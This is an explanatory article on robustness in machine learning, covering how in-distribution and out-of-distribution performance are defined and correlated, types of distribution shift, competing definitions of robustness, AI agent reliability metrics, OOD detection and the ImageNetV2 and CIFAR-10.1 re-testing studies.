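# Robustness in machine learning: how in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance are defined and how they correlate

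## What in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance are

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples, and researchers score it on examples that were not in its training data. Its in-distribution (ID) performance is its score on new examples from the same source as the training data, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is its score on examples from a different source. Published scores are usually ID scores, but people use models on data that differ from the training data, so it matters whether a better ID score comes with a better OOD score.

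Out-of-distribution performance can be much lower than in-distribution performance, as an example from tumour detection shows. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph-node slides. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the hospitals used in training and 70.3% on patches from a different hospital. Half the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%. The drop is probably due to differences in how laboratories stain their slides, which earlier work on similar data had found to be the main source of variation between hospitals.

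### Training, testing and the assumption behind both

Model builders start with pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label, here a patch and the word "tumour" or "normal". They put most of the pairs into a training set and keep the rest as a held-out test set, which they don't use for training.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What the builders would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over everything the source could produce:

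R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows the underlying distribution. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, the straightforward way out is to pick the model f with the smallest average loss on the n training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

That average makes the selected prediction rule look better than it is. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be chosen. A prediction rule can fit the training data by similar luck, and testing it on held-out examples reveals this.

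This assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example, in training and in testing, comes from one fixed probability distribution and no draw affects any other. If that holds, the held-out score is a fair estimate of the risk and gets more precise as the test set grows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) put the 95% confidence interval for a test set of 10,000 images at no more than one percentage point either way. In the hospital example, the data are not identically distributed, and no amount of extra test data from the old hospitals would reveal that.

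### Two distributions, one model

Write D for the distribution behind the training data and D′ for some other one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, define the two kinds of performance as the expected loss of the same model f under each:

ID: E[ℓ(f(x), y)] with (x, y) from D

OOD: E[ℓ(f(x), y)] with (x, y) from D′

With the 0-or-1 loss, accuracy is simply one minus these quantities.

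The difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance may not measure the effect of the shift alone, because the new data may also be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields, trained on pictures from Europe and used in North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to pick out, so the model might do worse in the denser fields even if it had trained there. A cleaner comparison trains one model on D and another on D′ or a mixture, then tests both on the same data from D′. On the wheat data, the model trained on a mixture scored 63.3% and the one trained on D scored 49.6%, so harder pictures did not explain all of the difference. But this comparison takes plenty of labelled data from D′, which people usually lack. It is more common to score one model on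 both test sets, as in the tumour example. The resulting gap is the one a user would notice, but it combines the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the new data.

Pretraining also requires researchers to choose which data counts as in-distribution (ID). They now pretrain many models on a large general dataset, often scraped from the web, before fine-tuning them on data for a particular task. Miller and colleagues use "ID" only for the task-specific data. If a model is pretrained on the photographs of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, its ID accuracy is its accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 pictures. This convention lets researchers compare models that were pretrained differently on the same ID and out-of-distribution test sets.

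Data labeled "OOD" is therefore not necessarily unfamiliar to the model. Sketches and paintings were a standard OOD test for models trained on photographs, but *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) reports at least 16 million such images in one web collection of 200 million. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that testers neither know nor control what web-trained models have seen, so they often cannot check whether the test data is unfamiliar.

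Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose to define OOD separately for each stage of training. An input is OOD for a stage if it is improbable under that stage's data. A coding request in an odd format may be ID for pretraining but OOD for the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. If the model failed on it, the problem would be in following instructions, not in missing knowledge. This definition is tidier, but applying it still requires knowing what data each stage used, and companies often do not disclose their pretraining data. Researchers who want certainty can control the training data themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a corpus of machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes and planted typos in a chosen share of the words. Although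 this is a toy setting, the typos are certainly OOD for a language model trained only on the clean stories.

### What can change

The joint probability of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts distribution shifts by which factor moves and which stays put.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and label, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The night images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

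In a label shift, the label frequencies, P(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), stays the same. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of diagnosing a disease from its symptoms when the disease becomes more common but still causes the same symptoms. This shift alone can change accuracy substantially. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 60% of sick patients and 98% of healthy ones. If 5% of patients are sick, its accuracy is 96.1%. In an epidemic where 40% are sick, the same classifier's accuracy is 82.8%.

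In concept shift, or concept drift, the relation between inputs and labels, P(y|x), changes while the inputs stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a newspaper article that is local news in one town and world news in another.

Real shifts can mix all of these. The tumour shift is probably mostly covariate, since the designers balanced the two labels and the stain differs. Koh and colleagues also distinguish shifts to new groups, such as a new hospital, from shifts in the proportions of groups already in the training data. In the second kind, a good average score can hide a bad score for a minority group.

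No method could handle every possible shift. For example, if the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped but the pictures stayed the same, no method could detect the change from unlabelled pictures. Good OOD performance therefore requires D and D′ to have something in common.

Distribution shifts can also be divided into natural and synthetic ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, such as separately collected photographs taken at night. They call it synthetic if researchers altered existing images to test models, for instance by darkening daytime photographs or adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Researchers can define synthetic shifts exactly and apply them to any image, which makes experiments easier to control, but Taori and colleagues found that robustness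 to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

### Spurious features

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training distribution but misleads in another. A common example is grass in photographs of cows. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so detecting grass is a successful way to detect cows, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes, but it fails when a cow appears somewhere else.

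A hypothetical example shows why ordinary testing misses this. In a collection with equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, 95% of the cows are on grass and 95% of the camels are on sand. A rule based only on the ground is therefore 95% accurate. ERM doesn't discourage this rule, because it lowers the average training loss like any other useful feature. Held-out photographs from the same collection have the same pairing of animal and ground, so the rule scores about 95% on them too, but it would score 5% on a collection with the pairing reversed.

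*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds in front of water, from those created by how people gathered the data. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example of the second kind. A startup wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. The two groups would have been easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease, so the test was almost useless for real patients.

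Statisticians use "spurious" a little differently, for any correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither affects the other, and both depend on the moon, yet the correlation is stable and could be useful for prediction. OOD performance depends on whether the correlations a model uses still hold under D′.

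### Reading the plot

Most of the evidence on ID and OOD performance comes as one kind of scatter plot. To make one, Miller and colleagues train many models on samples from D, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and so on. They score each model on the same two test sets, one from D and one from D′, and plot it as a point with ID accuracy on the x-axis and OOD accuracy on the y-axis. A model on the diagonal is equally accurate on both test sets, and a model ten percentage points below the diagonal is ten percentage points less accurate on D′ than on D.

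A model's accuracy under a distribution shift and the amount of accuracy it loses are different measures of performance. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under the shift, but the first loses much less accuracy. Which model counts as more robust depends on the definition, and researchers have used different ones.

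Such a plot shows how large the drop is, whether the models keep their ranking, and whether one score predicts the other. People often confuse these three properties. The following example uses four invented models and three invented OOD test sets.

| | ID accuracy | OOD set A | OOD set B | OOD set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 54% | 66% | 75% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 61% | 60% | 68% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 68% | 69% | 61% |
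| Model 4 | 95% | 75% | 63% | 54% |
| Average | 87.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Pearson correlation with ID | | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| R² | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average drop is 23 points in each set. In set A, the models rank the same on both scores, and the ID score predicts the OOD score exactly. In set B, the ID score doesn't help predict the OOD score. In set C, the ID score again predicts the OOD score exactly, but the ranking is reversed, so the model with the best ID score has the worst OOD score. The ranking can also stay the same when the points lie on a rising curve instead of a straight line.

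### Correlation and the probit scale

Pearson's correlation coefficient r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With x for ID accuracy, y for OOD accuracy and bars for averages over the models, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

It runs from −1, a perfect falling line, through 0, no linear relation, to 1, a perfect rising line.

R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the best-fitting line accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals r squared, so it drops the sign of r, and sets A and C both have an R² of 1. When R² is 0.99, the line's typical error is a tenth of the standard deviation of the OOD scores; when R² is 0.5, it is about seven tenths. For the same scatter around the line, a collection of models that ranges from terrible to excellent will tend to have a higher R² than a few models of nearly equal accuracy.

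Raw percentages are awkward for drawing lines because they stop at 0 and 100. The line through set A has a slope of 1.4, and for a model with 40% ID accuracy it predicts an OOD accuracy of −2%. Miller and colleagues therefore put both axes on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p by Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The interval from 95% to 99% is nearly twice as long on this scale as the interval from 90% to 95%, which seems reasonable because the error rate falls by four fifths over the first interval and by half over the second. The diagonal stays in place because both axes are transformed the same way. Taori and colleagues use the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which has much the same effect.

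Recht and colleagues give a simple model in which the probit scale is exactly right. Each image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a skill s and gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit transform cancels the outer Φ, so probit accuracy is a linear function of skill. The same holds for a second test set with its own μ and σ, so plotting the second probit accuracy against the first gives a straight line with slope √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and intercept (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1). Recht and colleagues use this model to illustrate how a line could arise and don't claim that real images follow it.

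If the two test sets have the same spread of difficulty, the slope is 1 and every model's accuracy is lower on the harder set by the same probit distance. A distance of 0.5 lowers an accuracy of 90% to 78% but an accuracy of 99% only to 97%, so the drop in percentage points can shrink as models improve even though the shift is no easier.

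## Robustness, generalisation and reliability: the competing definitions

People call a model robust if its accuracy changes little under a distribution shift, if its accuracy under the shift is high, or if its worst result is still acceptable. The first two definitions can rank models differently. In a hypothetical example from Taori and colleagues, model A scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and model B scores 90% ID and 76% OOD. Model A is more robust by the first definition because its accuracy drops by 5 points rather than 14, while model B is more robust by the second because its OOD accuracy is 1 point higher.

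| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | 5 points | 14 points | A |
| OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy | 0.94 | 0.84 | A |
| OOD accuracy | 75% | 76% | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 75% | 76% | B |

Someone who only wants correct answers should choose B. If a share q of the inputs is OOD, A's accuracy is 80 − 5q percent and B's is 90 − 14q percent, so B is more accurate for every q from 0 to 1.

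Stability is useful for planning because it shows how far users can rely on the ID score. A hospital that buys B would expect 10 errors per 100 patches and get 24, while one that buys A would expect 20 and get 25. If each hired just enough pathologists to correct the errors it expected, the hospital with B would be badly understaffed, even though B makes slightly fewer errors.

Worst-case performance can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the OOD test set contains equal numbers of patches from two hospitals. A scores 74% and 76% on them, and B scores 90% and 62%. The averages are still 75% and 76%, but A's worst score is 12 points higher than B's. Worst-case performance is the right measure if the model has to be acceptable at every hospital. But it depends heavily on which hospitals the testers include, and a hospital with few patches can have a very low score by chance.

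### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that the word "robust" is incomplete on its own, because it leaves open what should stay stable and under which changes. They define robustness as the relative stability of a target under interventions on a modifier. Anyone who calls a model robust then has to specify four things:

- the target T, which should stay stable, such as the model's accuracy
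- the modifier M, which changes, such as the source of the data
- the domain D_M, which is the set of changes that count
- the tolerance α, which is the largest acceptable change in the target

The target is robust if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D_M

where d is the distance between two values of the target. The notation do(M = m) comes from the theory of causation and means that something sets M to the value m, as opposed to someone merely observing that M has this value. So a claim of robustness is about cause and effect, for example that replacing the hospital's scanner would change accuracy by at most five points. The claim can be true even if the hospital keeps its old scanner.

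In an adversarial attack, for example, an attacker slightly changes an image's pixels to make a classifier err. Freiesleben and Grote mention noise, invisible to people, that makes a model classify moles as malignant tumours with high confidence. The target could be the label the model gives to one image, and the modifier would be the pixel values. The domain might be all changes of at most 2 steps per pixel on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The tolerance would be zero, because the label should not change. Nobody can try every change in this domain, because even a grey image of only 100 pixels has up to 5¹⁰⁰ variants. Failed attacks therefore don't prove that the model is robust, although a single successful one proves that it isn't.

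For a new hospital, the target is accuracy and the modifier is the hospital that supplies the slides. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the tumour classifier of Koh and colleagues isn't robust over any domain that includes the new hospital, because it lost about 23 points. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

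The modifier can also be part of training, such as the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Suppose a team trains the tumour classifier ten times with different seeds. All ten models score between 93% and 94% at the old hospitals, but between 65% and 80% at the new one. With accuracy as the target and a tolerance of two points, ID accuracy is robust to the seed but OOD accuracy isn't. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data allow many models with equal ID scores but different OOD scores. This lack of robustness is a property of the training procedure, since each finished model has only one seed.

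The domain can't include every possible shift, since no model can handle them all. Robustness also isn't always good. Saliency maps highlight the pixels supposed to have influenced a model's decision, and researchers found that some of these maps stay much the same when the model changes. Here the explanation is the target and the model is the modifier, and the stability is a bad sign because an explanation that hardly depends on the model isn't much help in understanding how the model works.

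### Generalisation, extrapolation and uncertainty

Freiesleben and Grote consider whether robustness is just another name for one of several existing concepts, which would leave little point in defining it separately.

ID generalisation concerns performance in an unchanging environment, whereas robustness concerns what happens when something changes. OOD generalisation is closer to robustness, but one objection is that the term doesn't specify the new distribution, how large a drop in performance is acceptable, or whether the model must also do well ID. Another is that it covers only performance, although predictions and explanations can also be robust.

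The objection about conditions for success applies to loose uses of the term, but a researcher can answer it by specifying the distribution D′ and a maximum drop. Even then, OOD performance is a level, such as 76%, while robustness in this framework is a limit on how far performance may drop. Model B can therefore have better OOD performance and still be less robust.

Extrapolation means predicting outside the range of the training data, for example predicting y at x = 10 after training only on values of x up to 5. It requires that P(y|x) stays the same, as in a covariate shift, whereas a model can be robust even when P(y|x) changes. In an epidemic, for example, the same cough is more likely to be a sign of the disease, but we can still ask whether a diagnostic model stays accurate. On this view, extrapolation is at most one kind of robustness. It is also hard to define what lies outside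 the training data when each example has thousands of dimensions.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how much a result might vary, weighting each possibility by its probability, whereas robustness gives every change in the domain equal weight. Suppose a scanner malfunctions on one day in a thousand, and on that day a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. Its expected accuracy is still 89.96%, but if the domain includes the malfunction, the model is not robust at any tolerance below 40 points. Freiesleben and Grote consider uncertainty estimates more useful for single predictions, since a doctor can ignore a prediction with high uncertainty. For judging a whole model they prefer robustness, because often nobody can assign probabilities to the situations it will meet.

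### Must a robust model be accurate?

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adopt this framework with a small but sensible change, counting only degradation. Freiesleben and Grote's formula limits change in either direction, so with an ordinary distance, a model whose accuracy rose from 80% to 95% at a new hospital would exceed a five-point tolerance. Ben Braiek and Khomh call a model robust if the specified changes don't push its performance "below the permitted tolerance level". Read literally, this sets a minimum score rather than a maximum drop, which can reverse which models count as robust. Model B passes with a minimum of 76% but fails with a maximum drop of five points, while the opposite is true of model A.

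They also hold that ID generalisation is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and Freiesleben and Grote agree. Their reason is that a model that hasn't learned the task in familiar conditions will most likely do badly in unfamiliar ones too. That is plausible, but defining robustness as stable performance doesn't make ID generalisation necessary. A classifier that flips a coin for each tumour patch would be right about half the time at every hospital, so its accuracy wouldn't drop. It would get a perfect 1 on one of the scores Ben Braiek and Khomh list, which divides accuracy on altered data by accuracy on the original data. A definition based on stability needs a separate requirement of good ID accuracy to exclude such a classifier.

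*A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) proposes two postulates about robustness. One is that robustness is independent of accuracy, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is always maximally robust. The other is that robustness depends only on the model and the classification problem, not on the tools used to test it, so the success rate of a particular attack program is only an estimate of robustness.

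Their basic measure starts from a rule Q for altering inputs at random, such as adding a little noise to an image. The robustness of a classifier f at an input x is the probability that the altered input x′ keeps its predicted label:

ρ(x) = Q(f(x′) = f(x) | x)

Measures of adversarial robustness differ in how much information they use. The simplest measures, such as the average distance from a point to the nearest place where the predicted label changes, need only the classifier. Others, such as the probability that a randomly drawn image has no adversarial variant within a given distance, also need the distribution of inputs. Measures that also use the correct labels can exclude alterations that turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

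The advantage of keeping robustness and accuracy apart is that Tibo and colleagues can then prove how they combine. Let α be the model's accuracy on the original data, ε the largest probability that an alteration changes the correct label, and δ the probability that it changes the predicted label. Then

accuracy on altered data ≥ α − ε − δ

If a model was right about the original input, and neither the correct label nor the prediction changed, it is still right about the altered input. For example, if alterations change 1% of the correct labels and 4% of the predictions, a model with 90% accuracy on the original data has at least 85% accuracy on the altered data. Its accuracy may be higher, since some of the changed predictions may have been wrong to begin with.

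Comparing each altered image with its original works well for synthetic shifts, where every altered image has one. Slides from a new hospital come from different patients, so there are no pairs to compare, and researchers would need a realistic model of how each old slide would have looked if it had been made there. Robustness also depends on whether the target is the model's prediction or its accuracy. A model that always answers "healthy" is perfectly robust in its predictions, which never change, but far from robust in its accuracy, which falls from 95% to 60% if the share of sick patients rises from 5% to 40%.

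### A theorem about robustness and generalisation

*Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) connects the two concepts mathematically, using a different definition of robustness. Under this definition, a model is robust if its loss on a test example is close to its loss on a similar training example.

To make this precise, they divide the set of all possible examples, each an input with its label, into K cells before looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a training example s and any other example z lie in the same cell, the trained model's losses on them differ by at most ε:

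|ℓ(s) − ℓ(z)| ≤ ε

The value of ε may depend on the training set. With the 0-1 loss, ε is zero when, within each cell that contains a training example, the model gets either every point right or every point wrong.

Now suppose that the n training examples are i.i.d. and that the loss never exceeds M. Xu and Mannor prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M √[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n]

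The two terms on the right correspond to two reasons training loss can differ from loss on new data. The loss on a new example may differ from the loss on training examples in the same cell, and ε bounds that difference. The training set may also contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others, and the square-root term bounds the resulting error. With ε = 0, M = 1, 1,000 cells, 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.12, so the error rate on new data is probably within 12 percentage points of the training error. Smaller cells make ε smaller but K larger. A simple grid is impractical for images because splitting the brightness range of each of just 100 pixels in half gives 2¹⁰⁰ cells, far more than any training set could fill.

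They also define weak robustness and prove that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is weakly robust. Weak robustness requires that, for nearly all possible test sets, the average test loss is at most the training loss plus an amount that shrinks to zero as both sets grow. This condition is already close to the definition of generalisation, which makes the equivalence less surprising.

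Both results assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. They concern ID generalisation, and say nothing yet about a new hospital. Xu and Mannor only conjecture that a similar bound holds for slightly different distributions, with an extra term for the difference. Their proof in fact extends easily. If μ(Cᵢ) is the probability of cell i under D and μ′(Cᵢ) its probability under D′, it is enough to add

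M Σ |μ(Cᵢ) − μ′(Cᵢ)|

to the right-hand side. If D′ produces only examples from cells that are empty under D, the sum is 2 and the extra term is 2M. The bound is then useless, because two losses between 0 and M can never differ by more than M. This kind of robustness guarantees OOD performance only if the new data mostly fall into cells that the training data also cover, in similar proportions.

### Definitions in standards and law

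The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definitions of robustness and reliability from the international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723. The framework defines robustness, which it also calls "generalizability", as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. A tumour classifier could be reliable at one hospital for years without being robust enough to work at another. The definition of robustness doesn't specify the circumstances or the acceptable loss of performance, so anyone testing for it must first specify both.

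The European Union's AI Act requires the AI systems it classes as high-risk to be robust. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a page with the legal text and a non-binding summary, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The summary describes resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults, and lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers usually treat resistance to adversarial examples as part of robustness, so a company could use the same test as evidence of either robustness or cybersecurity, depending on whose definitions it follows.

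Finck (2025) and co-authors interpret robustness and cybersecurity in the Act as resilience against disruptions of performance, and identify legal problems and shortcomings in the provisions. One practical difficulty is that the word "appropriate" doesn't specify a numerical value. The article leaves technical measurement to further work, and the Commission has to work with other organisations to encourage the development of benchmarks.

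Article 15 doesn't apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I, which covers products under existing EU safety law. The EU set these dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

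### The reliability of AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps, for instance by searching the web or changing a customer's booking, so a single accuracy score leaves out much of what its users care about. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, measured with twelve metrics, drawing on safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

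| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Success, kinds of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate whether it will succeed? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining both |
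| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Frequency and severity of rule violations |

Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one part of reliability. For each kind of change, they divide the success rate under the change by the normal success rate and cap the result at 1, so an improvement scores the same as no difference. They class variation between identical runs as inconsistency, but Freiesleben and Grote's framework could treat it as a lack of robustness, with success as the target and the run as the modifier.

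The consistency of success on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds in four out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails scores 1, just like one that always succeeds. As with Tibo and colleagues' constant classifier, a measure that is independent of accuracy gives some useless systems a perfect score, so people have to read it together with accuracy.

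Calibration and discrimination are also easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the tasks where it succeeds than on those where it fails. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

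Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded 24 other τ-bench tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. They had the agents attempt each task five times. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

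Reliability improved much less than accuracy over this period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled faulty tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were paraphrased. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, and the newest broke fewer rules. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task and vary more in which one they use.

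The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, as an agent that behaves well 99% of the time may do terrible damage in the remaining 1%. A score based only on calibration and rule violations would have shown clearer progress, so the headline result depends on which dimensions are included. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up on each, and other set-ups might give different profiles.

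### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

OOD generalisation and OOD detection are different abilities. A model generalises if it gives correct answers on data from a new distribution. A detector is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, so that the system can refuse to answer or refer the input to a person. For some inputs, refusing is the only good response. For example, if a classifier's only labels are dog breeds, it has no correct label for a photograph of a lorry.

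Detecting unusual inputs can make a model safer without improving any of its answers. Freiesleben and Grote describe detection as helping to keep the model within the domain where its performance is acceptable. Ben Braiek and Khomh value it for a similar reason, and add that it helps to filter out very unusual inputs first because uncertainty estimates are unlikely to be dependable on them.

Many OOD detectors work without retraining the model. They compute a score for each input and treat it as familiar if the score is above a threshold. A simple detector uses the probability the model assigns to its most likely class, on the theory that models tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often measure detection by the AUROC, which is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. A detector that is no better than chance has an AUROC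 of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

Several earlier studies had found that models with higher ID accuracy were also better at OOD detection. But these studies compared models with different architectures, or even different training datasets, so a larger or otherwise better network could have improved both scores. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) removed this confounder by comparing 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. It tested each model with 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, whose images ranged from objects resembling the ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

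Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection first rose with in-distribution (ID) accuracy and then fell slightly. The turning point was at about 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, so it measures whether two quantities tend to rise together without assuming a straight line. Between ID accuracy and AUROC, it was 0.38 below the turning point, −0.08 above it and 0.04 over all the models.

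The rise is weaker evidence that accuracy improves detection than it looks. Most of the models below the turning point had gone through adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images to make a model harder to attack. This training lowers ID accuracy and also reduces the differences between the model's output scores, which many detectors use. It could therefore have lowered both accuracy and detection without either affecting the other. The fall is very slight, and the correlation of −0.08 means that ID accuracy barely helps predict detection among the more accurate models.

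Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to training methods that raise accuracy but make familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart. One such method, MixUp, blends pairs of training images and their labels. Models trained this way had more compressed internal features and a narrower range of top output scores, so the scores for ID and OOD images overlapped more. The effect was pronounced for ReAct and SCALE, which adjust the network's internal activations before computing a score, negligible for two other detectors, and absent for one. Someone who changes the training method to gain accuracy should therefore retest the detector, even if the architecture and training data stay the same.

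## New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for almost ten years. If a team tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score, part of the gain may be luck on those particular images. To find out how much of the reported progress came from such luck, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and scored existing models on it.

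### Collecting the images again

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, in classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its makers chose them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 search keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each picture to its keyword and matched the keyword proportions in their new set, because the mix can be odd. For example, the most common keyword for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber". One researcher selected about 9,000 candidates under the original instructions, and another removed unclear ones. After removing near-duplicates, they had a test set of 2,000 pictures, called CIFAR-10.1.

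The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, nearly all of which come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For the new set, Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and select those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it.

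At least ten workers saw each image, and the grids included some of the original validation images. For each class, Recht and colleagues then drew ten new images with about the same distribution of selection frequencies as the original ones. The resulting 10,000 images, which they checked by hand for wrong labels, make up ImageNetV2.

The 34 models tested on CIFAR-10.1 and the more than 60 tested on ImageNetV2 ranged from methods older than deep networks to the best models of 2018.

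### Three possible causes of a drop

Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, drawn from distributions D and D′, and let A be a model's accuracy. The drop in accuracy has three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on the old test images has inflated the score. The second is the distribution gap, caused by differences between the old and new distributions. The third is the generalisation gap. Nobody had tuned a model on the new images, so this gap is only a small sampling error.

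Nobody can separate a single model's adaptivity gap from its distribution gap, because A(D) is unknown. Testing many models helps because later models have gone through more rounds of tuning. If tuning had mainly fitted models to the old test images, the adaptivity gap should have grown over the years, and later models should have gained little accuracy on the new images.

### What happened to the scores

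| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Best model, old and new score | 98.4%, 95.5% | 82.9%, 72.2% |
| Fitted line | new = 1.69 × old − 72.7 | new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 |
| 95% interval for the slope | 1.63 to 1.76 | 1.07 to 1.19 |

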